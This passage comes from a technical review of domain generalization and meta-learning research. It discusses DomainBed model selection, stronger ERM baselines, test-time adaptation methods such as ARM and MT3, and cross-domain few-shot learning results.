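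The earlier example of cows and camels shows how model selection can fail. Body shape identified the animal correctly in 75% of images in every domain, while background did so in 90% and 80% of images in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. Suppose one of the 20 trained models classifies by shape and another by background. On validation data from the training domains, the background model scores 85% on average and the shape model 75%. Leaving one domain out gives the same ranking, because background also predicts the animal well in the training domain that is held out. Both rules therefore select the background model, which will score 10% in the test domain, over the shape model, which would score 75%.

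On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain, scored 51.8% with validation on the training domains and 70.2% with validation on the test domain. The search had therefore found much better IRM models, but validation on the training domains did not select them. This does not explain MLDG's low score. MLDG rose only from 51.6% to 58.4%, while ERM rose from 52.0% to 58.5%, so even validation on the test domain found no MLDG model that outperformed ERM.

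Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Many earlier papers did not describe their rule, so some may have tuned on the test domain, which would give their algorithms an unfair advantage over baselines tuned without it.

### Why the baseline was so strong

On four data sets, DomainBed's ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find. It reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, against 84.5% for the best earlier method, and 67.5% on Office-Home, against 65.5%. They suspect the gains came from a larger network, strong augmentation (random changes to the training images), careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data.

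Earlier results support the first two. MASF's lead over ERM shrank with stronger networks, and transformed images alone brought most of the gain Chen and colleagues reported. Augmentation arguably simulates domain shift too, but without a trial step. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features. For example, a network that is trained with some of its images in grey is less likely to rely on colour. If the transformations happen to disrupt the cues that vary between domains, ERM gets part of the benefit MLDG was designed to provide.

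### Replies to the DomainBed result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their result does not refute earlier work, because some competing methods might beat ERM if given the same improvements. This caveat offers little support for MLDG, because DomainBed gave it the same network, augmentation and number of trials as ERM. However, 20 trials may search MLDG's settings less thoroughly, since it has at least one hyperparameter that ERM lacks, the weight β on the query loss. The caveat applies more strongly to MetaReg, Feature-Critic and MASF, which are not among the nine algorithms DomainBed compared.

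The data may also explain MLDG's weak results. VLCS and Office-Home, like PACS, provide only three training domains. It's not clear that more domains would have helped, though, since the related method Fish did worse than ERM on the WILDS wildlife photographs, which come from hundreds of domains.

Some of these shifts may be impossible for any algorithm to learn from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network that has seen only photographs should be able to recognize cartoons. In practice, anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few, so the researchers suggest more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals. If most of the benchmark's shifts are unlearnable, all the algorithms will score near the same ceiling, and the scores can't be used to judge their relative merits. But ERM gained about two points when the researchers chose its hyperparameters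 on the test domain, which suggests that it had not reached a ceiling.

### A stronger baseline

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) later confirmed that ERM could be improved without changing its loss. The method, also called ERM++, starts from better pretrained weights and trains the new classification layer alone for a few hundred steps before updating the rest. It trains until accuracy on held-out data from the training domains stops rising, whereas DomainBed stops after a fixed and fairly small number of steps. It then trains again with the held-out data included. The final model averages the parameters over the course of training.

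With a ResNet-50 on the five non-digit DomainBed data sets, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for the older ERM recipe and 63.6% for MLDG. Nearly all of the 0.6-point difference between ERM and MLDG comes from DomainNet, where MLDG had been slightly ahead in the original DomainBed run. Removing parameter averaging hurt ERM++ most, lowering its average to 65.9%. Without the better starting weights it averaged 67.6%, and without the second round of training 67.7%.

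MLDG ran on an older training recipe than ERM++, so the 5.3-point gap between them does not measure the effect of the trial step. Teterwak and colleagues' main comparison does not include a run that adds MLDG to ERM++, but it does include such runs for two other methods. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, gained 1.7 points over the old ERM but only 0.5 over ERM++. DIWA, which averages several separately trained networks, gained 3.8 points over the old ERM and 0.4 over ERM++. MLDG only tied with the old ERM, so it would have to behave quite differently from these two methods to improve much on ERM++.

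### What the network saw in pretraining

Teterwak and colleagues also applied ERM++ to ViT-B, a vision transformer, starting from weights pretrained in different ways. The last two rows of the table are for weights from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images. Accuracy is again the average over five data sets, in percent.

| Pretraining | Images | Accuracy |
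|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.4 million | 65.3 |
| A larger version of ImageNet | 14 million | 67.5 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 76.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 78.6 |

The 13-point spread is far larger than any difference between algorithms in DomainBed. DINOv2 did better than CLIP with about a third as many images, so the number of images alone does not explain the spread.

These results make it harder to say what the benchmark measures. Withholding the PACS sketches during fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining, keeps them unfamiliar to the model only if it saw no similar sketches in pretraining. A collection of 400 million web images surely contains many. To estimate the overlap, Teterwak and colleagues used LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, as a stand-in for such pretraining data. They drew 200 images from each benchmark data set, found the closest match to each in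 LAION-400M, and inspected the pairs by eye. About 9% of the sampled images from PACS, 8% from Office-Home and 7.5% from DomainNet had a duplicate that was identical except for slight cropping. They found no duplicates for VLCS or Terra Incognita.

CLIP can also classify images without fine-tuning, by comparing them with the class names. On PACS it reached 96.1% this way, about ten points more than DomainBed's ERM trained on three of the four styles. Over the five data sets it averaged 68.3%, almost the same as ERM++ with a ResNet-50. Neither Terra Incognita nor VLCS has duplicates in LAION, but CLIP did badly on Terra Incognita (23.1%) and well on VLCS (82.4%), so exact copies evidently do not fully explain its results. VLCS consists of ordinary photographs of a kind that any pretraining collection will include.

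Two WILDS data sets are less like web images. FMoW contains satellite images, and PCAM contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | FMoW | PCAM |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 19.7 | 55.3 |
| ERM++ from ResNet-50 weights | 48.1 | 89.4 |
| ERM++ from CLIP weights | 48.2 | 93.7 |
| ERM++ from DINOv2 weights | 54.8 | 95.9 |

On the satellite images, CLIP's pretraining gave no advantage over the ResNet-50, although it raised accuracy on PACS from 89.8% to 96.2%. DINOv2 helped on both WILDS sets and raised accuracy on Terra Incognita from just over 50% to 67.4%. Pretraining on images similar to those in the test domain therefore probably explains a good part of the gains on the web-based benchmarks, but better pretraining also helps on images that the network is unlikely to have been trained on. The estimate is rough because neither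 CLIP nor DINOv2 was trained on LAION.

Methods such as MLDG assume that robustness has to come from the training domains. Teterwak and colleagues point out that the pretraining data may resemble the test domain more closely than the training domains do, in which case the main danger is that fine-tuning erases what the network learned in pretraining. Plain ERM averaged only 61.1% with a ViT-B, less than with the smaller ResNet-50. Parameter averaging and a gentler start to fine-tuning both keep the model near its pretrained weights, which MLDG's trial step is not designed to do.

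### When the source of the data predicts the label

In six of DomainBed's seven data sets, the domains differ in how the images look but not, as far as anyone knows, in how an image relates to its label. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this diversity shift, in which an irrelevant feature, such as drawing style, takes values in the test domain that it never took in training. In correlation shift, the same values occur but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST. They cite a comparison in which algorithms that did well on one kind of shift tended to do poorly on the other. DomainBed's averages are therefore weak evidence of how well an algorithm handles correlation shift.

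In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a form of correlation shift they call provenance shift, in which the data's source no longer predicts the label as it did during training. For example, one hospital may have contributed notes chosen because they mention drug abuse. A classifier can learn that this hospital's characteristic abbreviations signal drug abuse, and will then raise false alarms when the hospital sends ordinary notes.

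The researchers built this shift into six text-classification tasks. The examples are grouped by data source in three tasks and by an attribute, such as the patient's sex or the text's genre, in the other three. They sampled the training data so that about 20% of examples in one group and 80% in the other had the positive label, and reversed these shares in the test data. The overall share of positive labels and the sizes of the two groups stayed the same. They fine-tuned the language model BERT with 18 algorithms, tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and task, and ran the best setting five times.

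They mention MLDG in their literature review but did not test it. Of the algorithms they tested, Fish is the most closely related to MLDG. The table gives worst-case accuracy after the reversal, in percent.

| Method | Groups are sources | Groups are attributes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57 | 38 |
| Fish | 56 | 37 |
| ERM, repeating examples to balance the data | 64 | 56 |
| ERM, discarding examples to balance the data | 65 | 62 |

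Fish did no better than ERM, and it took more than twice as long per training step. Balancing the data before training, which removes the link between group and label, worked much better than Fish, even when it meant throwing data away.

The toy classifier with cows and camels can be adapted to show why gradient agreement fails here. Suppose it has an input that marks the source, coded +1 for the source with 80% positive labels and −1 for the source with 20%. The marker matches the label in 80% of examples in both sources, because its sign is that of the majority label in each. The gradient for its weight is −½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.3 in both sources, so rewarding gradient agreement does not discourage use of the marker. After the reversal the gradient is +0.3. With balanced data it would have been zero from the start.

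Better model selection does not solve the problem either. Tan and colleagues tracked ERM throughout training, and its accuracy on the reversed data never came near its accuracy on data like the training set, so even an oracle could not have picked a good stopping point. Performance on the training distribution also did not predict performance after the reversal. The size of the shift in the link between group and label was a much better predictor, so a developer can estimate the drop in performance by sampling test sets with different degrees of shift.

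The experiments cover only two groups, two labels and one direction of shift. Balancing also requires knowing each training example's group, and it gets harder with many small groups because the rarest combination of group and label limits how much data remains.

### Meta-learning from hard examples

Meta-learning can do much better on a false cue if its query set contains examples where the cue fails. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network already trained with ERM and repairs only its last layer, a linear classifier. Its premise is that ERM often learns useful features along with misleading ones, and goes wrong mainly in how the last layer weights them.

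1. Freeze the network except for the last layer, and compute the features of a sample of training images with equal numbers from each class. These features are the support set.
2. From the validation data, take the examples in each class with the highest loss. This is the query set, or hard set.
3. In the inner loop, update the last layer for 10 to 15 steps on the support features.
4. In the outer loop, change the support features themselves so that the updated layer does better on the hard set. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
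5. Train the last layer on the edited features, then return to step 2.

This method's outer loop changes the training data, whereas MLDG's changes the model. Because the algorithm differentiates through a single linear layer, it takes a few minutes on one GPU. To see what the edits did, Yazdan Parast and colleagues applied the method to CLIP's features and used an image generator to turn the results into pictures. On Waterbirds, a set of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, the edits moved waterbirds onto land and landbirds onto water, producing the rare combinations without any instruction to look for backgrounds.

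The next table gives worst-case accuracy in percent. DFR, the most informative baseline, retrains the last layer with ordinary ERM on validation data balanced across groups.

| Data set | Misleading cue | ERM | DFR | HSFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.6 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| CelebA (blond or not) | Gender | 30.6 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Dominoes (car or truck) | A digit below the picture | 78.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
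| MetaShift (cat or dog) | Background | 64.1 | 72.8 | 77.2 |

HSFM beats ERM by 12 to 59 points, but on three of the four data sets it beats DFR by less than one point. Yazdan Parast and colleagues took the DFR figures from an earlier paper, so differences of this size may not mean much. Most of the improvement over ERM seems to come from having the right validation data. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,018 on water, while the validation set has 133 of each. In Dominoes, too, a cue predicts the label in the training set but not in the validation set.

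HSFM's lead over DFR is larger on MetaShift, but the validation images, like the test images, show cats and dogs on shelves, while the training images do not. The outer loop therefore had 81 labelled images from the test domain. DDB, which generates extra training images, reached 81.2% on MetaShift.

CelebA is the most persuasive case for the hard set. Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation data are men, about the same share as in training, so the validation data is not balanced by gender. HSFM did not use gender labels in training, whereas DFR needs them to balance its data. Selecting the examples with the highest loss was apparently enough to emphasize the rare group. However, HSFM did use group labels to choose hyperparameters, and average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.6%.

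## Learning to adapt from unlabelled test data

The methods compared in DomainBed classify each test image without using any other data from the new domain. In practice, a model often has several inputs from the same domain. A handwriting recognizer usually receives whole sentences or pages from one person. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (ARM), Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) proposed training a model to adapt to a batch of unlabelled inputs before it predicts their labels.

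The main example in the ARM paper is a handwritten mark that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a", depending on who wrote it. A fixed classifier gives identical images the same label, so if 60% of the people who make the mark mean "2", it can be right about the mark at most 60% of the time, however much data it trains on. The writer's other characters can show which one was meant. In the example, the writer's 2s have no loop, so the mark is probably an "a". A model trained with ERM answered "2". The ARM model also answered "2" when it had only two unlabelled characters to adapt to, but with 50 it correctly answered "a".

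### Training on the result of adaptation

ARM needs training data sorted by domain, which here means by writer. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Pick a training domain at random and draw K labelled examples from it.
2. Set the labels aside and adapt the model's parameters θ to the inputs alone, giving θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ). The adaptation procedure h may have parameters φ of its own.
3. Predict a label for each of the K inputs with the adapted model, and compute the loss against the true labels.
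4. Change θ and φ so as to lower that loss.

If g is the prediction model, the objective is to minimize

(1/K) Σ loss(g(x_k; θ′), y_k),

averaged over domains and batches. At test time, the model adapts as in step 2 and then predicts, so it needs no labels.

ARM can evaluate the adapted model on the same examples used for adaptation, because the adaptation step uses no labels that the model could memorize. Unlike MAML, it therefore needs no separate query set.

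Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of h.

- *Context network (ARM-CML).* A second network converts each input into a vector and averages the vectors over the batch. The prediction network receives this average along with each image.
- *Normalization statistics (ARM-BN).* Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation. Normally the network stores averages of these statistics during training and uses them at test time. ARM-BN recomputes them from the test batch.
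- *Learned loss (ARM-LL).* A small network reads the model's outputs and computes a loss that needs no labels. The model takes one gradient step on this loss. The outer loop adjusts the small network so that the step also lowers the true loss.

Recomputing normalization statistics on the test batch can correct for a shift in the inputs. Suppose a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on the training images, and a brighter camera adds 4 to every value. A value of 12, which should be normalized to 1, becomes 16, and normalizing it with the stored statistics gives 3. The test batch has mean 14 and the same standard deviation, so normalizing with the recomputed statistics gives 1 again.

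This correction doesn't require meta-training. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, applied it to ordinarily trained networks by changing one line of code. ARM-BN also draws each training batch from a single domain, so the network trains with the kind of statistics it will encounter in use.

### How much comes from meta-training

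One of the main tests used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Zhang and colleagues trained on 262 writers and tested on 35 others. Another main test used CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs normally used only for testing. Here they also trained on corrupted photographs, using 56 corruptions, with each severity level counted separately, and tested on 22 others. Most of the test corruptions were of new types, but some closely resembled those used in training. For example, the model was trained on Gaussian noise and three kinds of blur, then tested on impulse noise and motion blur. The scores are therefore not comparable with those from the usual CIFAR-10-C protocol.

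The preprint reported large gains from meta-training. Worst-case accuracy on FEMNIST was 62.9% for ERM, 66.9% with recomputed statistics alone and 72.6% for ARM-BN. On CIFAR-10-C the figures were 49.6%, 62.5% and 71.1%. Zhang and colleagues replaced these numbers in the final 2021 version, after rewriting much of their code, tuning all the methods further and standardizing results across their computers. ARM-BN's lead over recomputed statistics alone shrank from 8.6 points to 1.1 on CIFAR-10-C. On FEMNIST, ARM-BN went from 5.7 points ahead to 1.2 points behind, though its standard error was 3.2 points.

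The next table gives worst-case accuracy, in percent, from the final version. "Mixed" means the training batches came from all the domains together, and "single" means each batch came from one domain. Tiny ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, split like CIFAR-10-C. The Rotated MNIST test uses the same rotations as training, but some are rare in the training data.

| Adaptation | Training batches | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
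|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | Mixed | 74.5 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 20.3 |
| Normalization statistics | Mixed | 78.0 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 26.5 |
| Normalization statistics | Single | 83.3 | 64.5 | 61.7 | 28.3 |
| Context network | Mixed | 63.5 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 26.3 |
| Context network | Single | 88.0 | 70.9 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Learned loss | Mixed | 79.9 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 21.6 |
| Learned loss | Single | 88.9 | 67.0 | 61.2 | 25.4 |

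On the corrupted photographs, most of the gain over ERM comes from recomputing the normalization statistics on the test batch. This adds 6.5 points on CIFAR-10-C without any meta-training, and meta-training on single-domain batches adds only 1.1 more. The context network depends much more on this training. On FEMNIST, it does slightly worse than ERM when trained on mixed batches, but 8.5 points better than ERM when trained on single-writer batches. This makes sense because new normalization statistics correct a simple shift even without meta-training, whereas a context network has to be trained to adapt before it is useful.

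Single-domain batches require a domain label for every training example. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues tried to do without these labels on Rotated MNIST by using a generative model to sort the images into 12 groups. With these groups, ARM-CML reached a worst-case accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 74.3% for ERM and 88.7% for ARM-CML with the true rotations.

### When the inputs reveal the rule

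ARM can only help if the unlabelled inputs carry information about how to label them. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem for the ideal case, in which the distribution of inputs in a domain, p(x), fully determines the labelling rule, p(y|x). The best adaptive model then does as well in every domain as the best classifier built for that domain. If the rule varies independently of the inputs, the batch doesn't help. For example, if a hospital changed its definition of a disease but saw the same patients, its unlabelled batch would be the same as before.

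The batch must also provide information that the single input doesn't. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) makes this a condition for any benefit from context. PACS probably doesn't meet it, because one image is enough to tell a sketch from a photograph, so an ordinary classifier can already treat the two differently. In the paper's toy experiment with overlapping domains, the model needed more inputs to tell the domains apart when they were closer together. The average of n inputs has a standard error proportional to 1/√n, so telling two domains apart takes about four times as many inputs when the distance between their means is halved.

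Even if the batch identifies the rule, the model may not have learned to use it. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the link between background and label reverses in the test domain. If background and body shape mispredict the label independently, they predict the same label in 70% and 65% of images in the two training domains, but in only 30% of test images. A batch of a hundred unlabelled photographs would therefore show that something about the background had changed. But a model trained only on the first two domains never had to reverse its use of the background, and the ARM objective does not train it to do so.

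Colored MNIST has the same structure, and relative to its rivals, ARM does better there than on any other DomainBed data set. Xin and colleagues reproduce repository figures of 56.2% for ARM and 51.5% for MLDG. ARM's figure is an average, like the earlier ones for this data set, so it doesn't show how ARM performs when the reversed domain is held out.

ARM does worse than ERM on DomainBed's five non-digit data sets, averaging 61.7% against 63.3% in the results collected in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (2022). Most of the difference comes from DomainNet, where ARM scores 35.5% and ERM 40.9%. Zhang and colleagues point out that DomainBed offers only three to six domains per data set, while their own tests have between 14 and several hundred. With so few domains to train on, ARM may have overfitted to them.

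The WILDS data sets have more natural shifts, and Zhang and colleagues' results on them vary widely.

| Data set | Measure | ERM | Recomputed statistics | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue images | Accuracy | 70.3 | 88.6 | 87.2 |
| RxRx1, treatments applied to cells | Accuracy | 29.9 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | Average over species | 31.0 | 13.8 | 23.2 |
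| FMoW, satellite images | Worst-case accuracy | 32.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 |

On the tumour images, recomputing the statistics greatly improves performance, and meta-training adds no further gain. On the cell and wildlife images, recomputing the statistics alone worsens performance, and much of meta-training's benefit comes from reversing that loss. ARM-BN scores 1.3 points higher than ERM on the cell images and 7.8 points lower on the wildlife images. On the satellite images, meta-training makes results worse. Nado and colleagues likewise found that recomputing the statistics worked less well on natural shifts than on artificial corruptions, and gave mixed results with pretrained networks.

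### Mixed, skewed and small batches

In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, every batch comes from one domain, but a real stream of inputs may mix domains. Suppose half of a batch comes from a camera that adds 4 to the feature in the earlier example, and half from a camera that subtracts 4. The batch mean is still 10, so recomputing it corrects neither half. The standard deviation rises from 2 to about 4.5, and dividing by this larger number squeezes together the values that distinguish the classes.

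Skewed class frequencies cause a different problem. If a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a balanced batch has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so normalization leaves the values unchanged. If 90% of the batch are cats, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6, and the value for a cat drops to 0.33, much closer to the boundary at 0. If all of them are cats, the value is exactly 0 and the feature can't distinguish cats from dogs. This might partly explain why new statistics did so badly on the wildlife photographs, since a single camera may record mostly one or two species, but the experiment didn't test this.

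ARM can adapt using small batches of test inputs. ARM-CML and ARM-BN can update their averages after each new input, without storing the earlier ones. In the preprint, models trained on batches of 50 came close to their full accuracy after 10 inputs on Rotated MNIST and 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C. But ARM can fail badly when it has only the input it is classifying. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) reports an average accuracy on FEMNIST of 49.5% for ARM without context, 83.9% for ARM with 25 context inputs, and 79.3% for ERM.

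### Attention to single examples

Gupta and colleagues think averaging is a weakness of ARM. If only one character out of 50 shows how a writer forms an "a", it contributes only a fiftieth of the average. Their alternative, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), uses a transformer, which can give more weight to the earlier inputs that are relevant to the current one.

During training, ICRM draws a sequence of examples from one domain. It predicts each example's label from its input and all the earlier inputs, without their labels, and adds up the losses. The first example has no context, so the model also learns to predict from a single input. In theory, the ideal ICRM model, given no context, behaves the same as ERM.

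The table gives average accuracy in percent, both without context and with 100 unlabelled inputs from the test domain. The ARM version here is the context network.

| Data set | ERM | ARM, 0 inputs | ARM, 100 inputs | ICRM, 0 inputs | ICRM, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2 | 36.5 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
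| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 39.2 |

These runs only partly reproduce ARM's original results. ARM again improves average accuracy on FEMNIST, but with 100 inputs its accuracy on the worst writer is 58.8%, no better than ERM's 59.0% and well below ICRM's 70.6%. Zhang and colleagues had reported that ARM improved worst-writer accuracy by 8.5 points.

ICRM's gains don't all come from adaptation. On FEMNIST, it needs context to beat ERM, and its advantage depends on training with one writer at a time. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the writers in each training sequence, accuracy with 100 inputs fell from 87.8% to 80.9%. On the tumour images, by contrast, ICRM is 23 points ahead of ERM without context, and mixing the domains in training makes no difference. Nearly all of the gain on Tiny ImageNet-C also remains without context. The researchers suggest that training with context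 produces better image features, which help even when the context is missing.

They also trained the same transformer without context, to check whether the architecture explained the gain. It scored 29.7% on Tiny ImageNet-C, less than the ordinary network, so the architecture alone does not explain the gain. On the tumour images it scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing between two classes. This baseline may not have trained properly, which makes ICRM's large lead on that data set hard to interpret.

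Gupta and colleagues also prove that, when each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cluster, a learner exists that predicts as well as possible in certain new domains. Unlabelled inputs can show where the two clusters are but not which class each belongs to, so the learner has to identify the classes by comparison with the training domains. The proof therefore assumes that the new domain resembles some training domain more closely than it resembles any training domain with its two classes swapped. It doesn't guarantee that ICRM's training will find this learner.

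### Adapting to a single image

When each input may come from a different domain, there is no useful batch to adapt to. Test-time training, a method from 2020, adapts to one image at a time. During training, a network learns to classify images and to do a second task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. At test time, the method updates the features that both tasks share by taking a few gradient steps on the second task, using altered copies of the test image. The network then classifies the image.

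Lowering a loss computed without labels doesn't always improve accuracy. TENT, another method that Gupta and colleagues tested, updates the model to make its predictions on the test inputs more confident. With 100 inputs, this raised accuracy on the tumour images from 67.9% to 89.4% but lowered it on Tiny ImageNet-C from 31.7% to 2.1%.

Bartler, Bühler and colleagues (2021), in *MT3*, used meta-learning to find starting parameters from which the unlabelled step does help. Their unlabelled loss is lower when the network represents two altered copies of an image similarly. The inner loop takes one step on this loss. The outer loop then lowers the classification loss at the updated parameters, along with a small multiple of the unlabelled loss. To simulate domain shift, the algorithm applies the same random change, such as blur or added noise, to every image in a task.

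Bartler and colleagues trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C. Their comparison includes joint training, which uses the same image changes but minimizes the two losses together, without an inner loop. Accuracy is in percent.

| Training | Before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 64.3 | – |
| Joint training | 74.0 | 73.5 |
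| MT3 | 71.4 | 75.6 |

Meta-training clearly changes the effect of the adaptation step, which raises accuracy by 4.2 points for MT3 but lowers it by half a point after joint training. Before the step, though, MT3 is 2.6 points less accurate than joint training, much as MAML in the one-parameter example gave up accuracy before the step to gain more after it. So MT3's net benefit over joint training without adaptation is 1.6 points, while joint training gains 9.7 points over classification alone. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the net benefit is 0.9 points. Some of the practice changes overlap with the test corruptions, notably Gaussian noise and brightness, and the researchers advise caution about the gains on those corruptions.

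MT3 also needs more computation for every prediction, since it processes 32 pairs of altered copies of the image and takes a gradient step before classifying it. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026), which studies how to recognize hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles, compares a MAML-based method with one that aligns the statistics of unlabelled signals. The MAML-based method also needs more computation, because it sends gradients back through the whole network, while the alignment method works on features from an intermediate layer. Meta-training had a clear advantage over simpler supervised baselines, but that comparison doesn't show whether meta-training improves adaptation from unlabelled signals.

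## Few-shot learners on unfamiliar kinds of data

A model can often learn from a few labelled examples what it can't learn from unlabelled inputs, namely how inputs relate to labels in a new domain. This is called few-shot learning. In a "5-way 5-shot" task, the support set has five labelled examples of each of five classes, and the learner sorts the query examples into those classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

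Meta-training needs many labelled practice tasks, and there may be too little labelled data for satellite images or rare diseases to build them. Researchers therefore often build the tasks from everyday photographs and hope that the ability to learn carries over to the new kind of data. The main alternative to meta-learning is to pretrain an ordinary classifier on the same photographs and fine-tune it on each new support set.

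### New classes and new kinds of image

Many few-shot experiments use mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of everyday photographs with 600 images each. Researchers usually train on 64 of the classes and test on 20 others, so the test classes are new but the kind of image is familiar. PACS instead tests familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. In cross-domain few-shot learning, both the classes and the kind of image are new, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the images alone.

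How much new data differ from the training data varies a lot. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) notes that mini-ImageNet's 64 training classes include only three kinds of bird, none of them in CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. A learner trained on mini-ImageNet has to make finer distinctions on CUB, but still on ordinary colour photographs. Chest X-rays differ more, because they have no colour or perspective and show nothing that appears in everyday photographs.

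Prototypical networks (ProtoNet), a widely used meta-learning method, illustrate how few-shot learning can go wrong on unfamiliar kinds of data. ProtoNet averages the features of each class's support examples to get a prototype, and assigns each query to the nearest prototype. Meta-training adjusts the features to make these assignments accurate on the practice tasks.

Suppose the network computes two features, shape and texture. In a set of skin images, melanomas have texture 1 and harmless moles have texture −1, while shape varies widely in both classes and doesn't help distinguish them. With five examples per class, the melanoma prototype might by chance fall at (−1, 1) and the mole prototype at (1, −1). A new melanoma at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 9 from the melanoma prototype and 5 from the mole prototype, so ProtoNet classifies it as a mole. A classifier fitted to the ten support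 examples could learn to ignore shape. But if the network had no texture feature, refitting the classifier wouldn't help, and the features would have to change.

### Meta-learners against fine-tuning

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, compared four meta-learners and a simple baseline using the same code. The baseline freezes the pretrained features and trains a new linear classifier on the support set. When they trained a four-layer network on some CUB species and tested it on others, ProtoNet reached 76.4% on 5-way 5-shot tasks and the baseline 64.2%. When they trained a ResNet-18 on mini-ImageNet and tested it on CUB, the order reversed, with the baseline at 65.6%, ProtoNet at 62.0% and MAML at 51.3%. The deeper network explains part of the reversal, since the gaps in accuracy between methods also narrowed within CUB as the network got deeper.

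Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, studied much larger domain shifts. They trained a ResNet-10 on mini-ImageNet and tested it on photographs of diseased crops (CropDiseases), satellite images (EuroSAT), skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays (ChestX), with 5, 20 or 50 examples per class. The table gives 5-shot accuracy in percent, followed by the average over all 12 combinations of dataset and number of examples. MatchingNet labels a query by its similarity to each support example, and MetaOpt learns features that suit a linear classifier.

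| Method | CropDiseases | EuroSAT | ISIC | ChestX | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained random network | 69.7 | 58.0 | 37.9 | 21.8 | 54.0 |
| MatchingNet | 66.4 | 64.5 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 50.2 |
| MetaOpt | 68.4 | 64.4 | 36.3 | 22.5 | 57.4 |
| ProtoNet | 79.7 | 73.3 | 39.6 | 24.1 | 59.8 |
| Pretrained, features frozen | 87.5 | 75.7 | 43.6 | 25.4 | 64.2 |
| Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned | 89.3 | 79.1 | 48.1 | 26.0 | 67.2 |

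Fine-tuning beat the best meta-learner by about 7.5 percentage points on average. The paper's headline figure of 12.8% seems to be a relative difference. Every method did worse as the images became less like everyday photographs, and with five examples per class, none did much better than guessing on the X-rays.

Two of the averages are misleading. MatchingNet falls below the random network only because its accuracy drops sharply at 50 examples per class. Without those tasks, both average 51.6%. MAML ran out of memory on the four 50-shot tasks, and its published average of 38.8% counts them as zero. On the eight combinations it completed, MAML averages 58.1%, the same as ProtoNet, while fine-tuning averages 64.5%.

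*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports results much more favourable to meta-learning. Its benchmark combines ten image collections, and the tasks vary in the number of classes and examples. The paper also introduces Proto-MAML, which initialises MAML's last layer from ProtoNet's prototypes and then updates the whole network. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on 712 ImageNet classes.

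| Test data | Fine-tuning | ProtoNet | Proto-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 66.8 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Aircraft | 68.7 | 53.1 | 56.0 |
| Birds (CUB) | 57.3 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Quick Draw sketches | 42.6 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| MSCOCO, everyday objects | 34.9 | 41.0 | 43.7 |
| Average of the nine sets other than ImageNet | 58.2 | 56.7 | 58.4 |

Triantafillou and colleagues compare methods by average rank, which puts Proto-MAML clearly first, but its average accuracy on the nine unfamiliar datasets is level with that of fine-tuning. The bird result contradicts Chen and colleagues (2019), who found fine-tuning ahead on the same collection. One likely reason is that the 712 training classes include many more birds than mini-ImageNet's 64 classes do, so the practice tasks were more like the test tasks.

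### Why the practised learners fell behind

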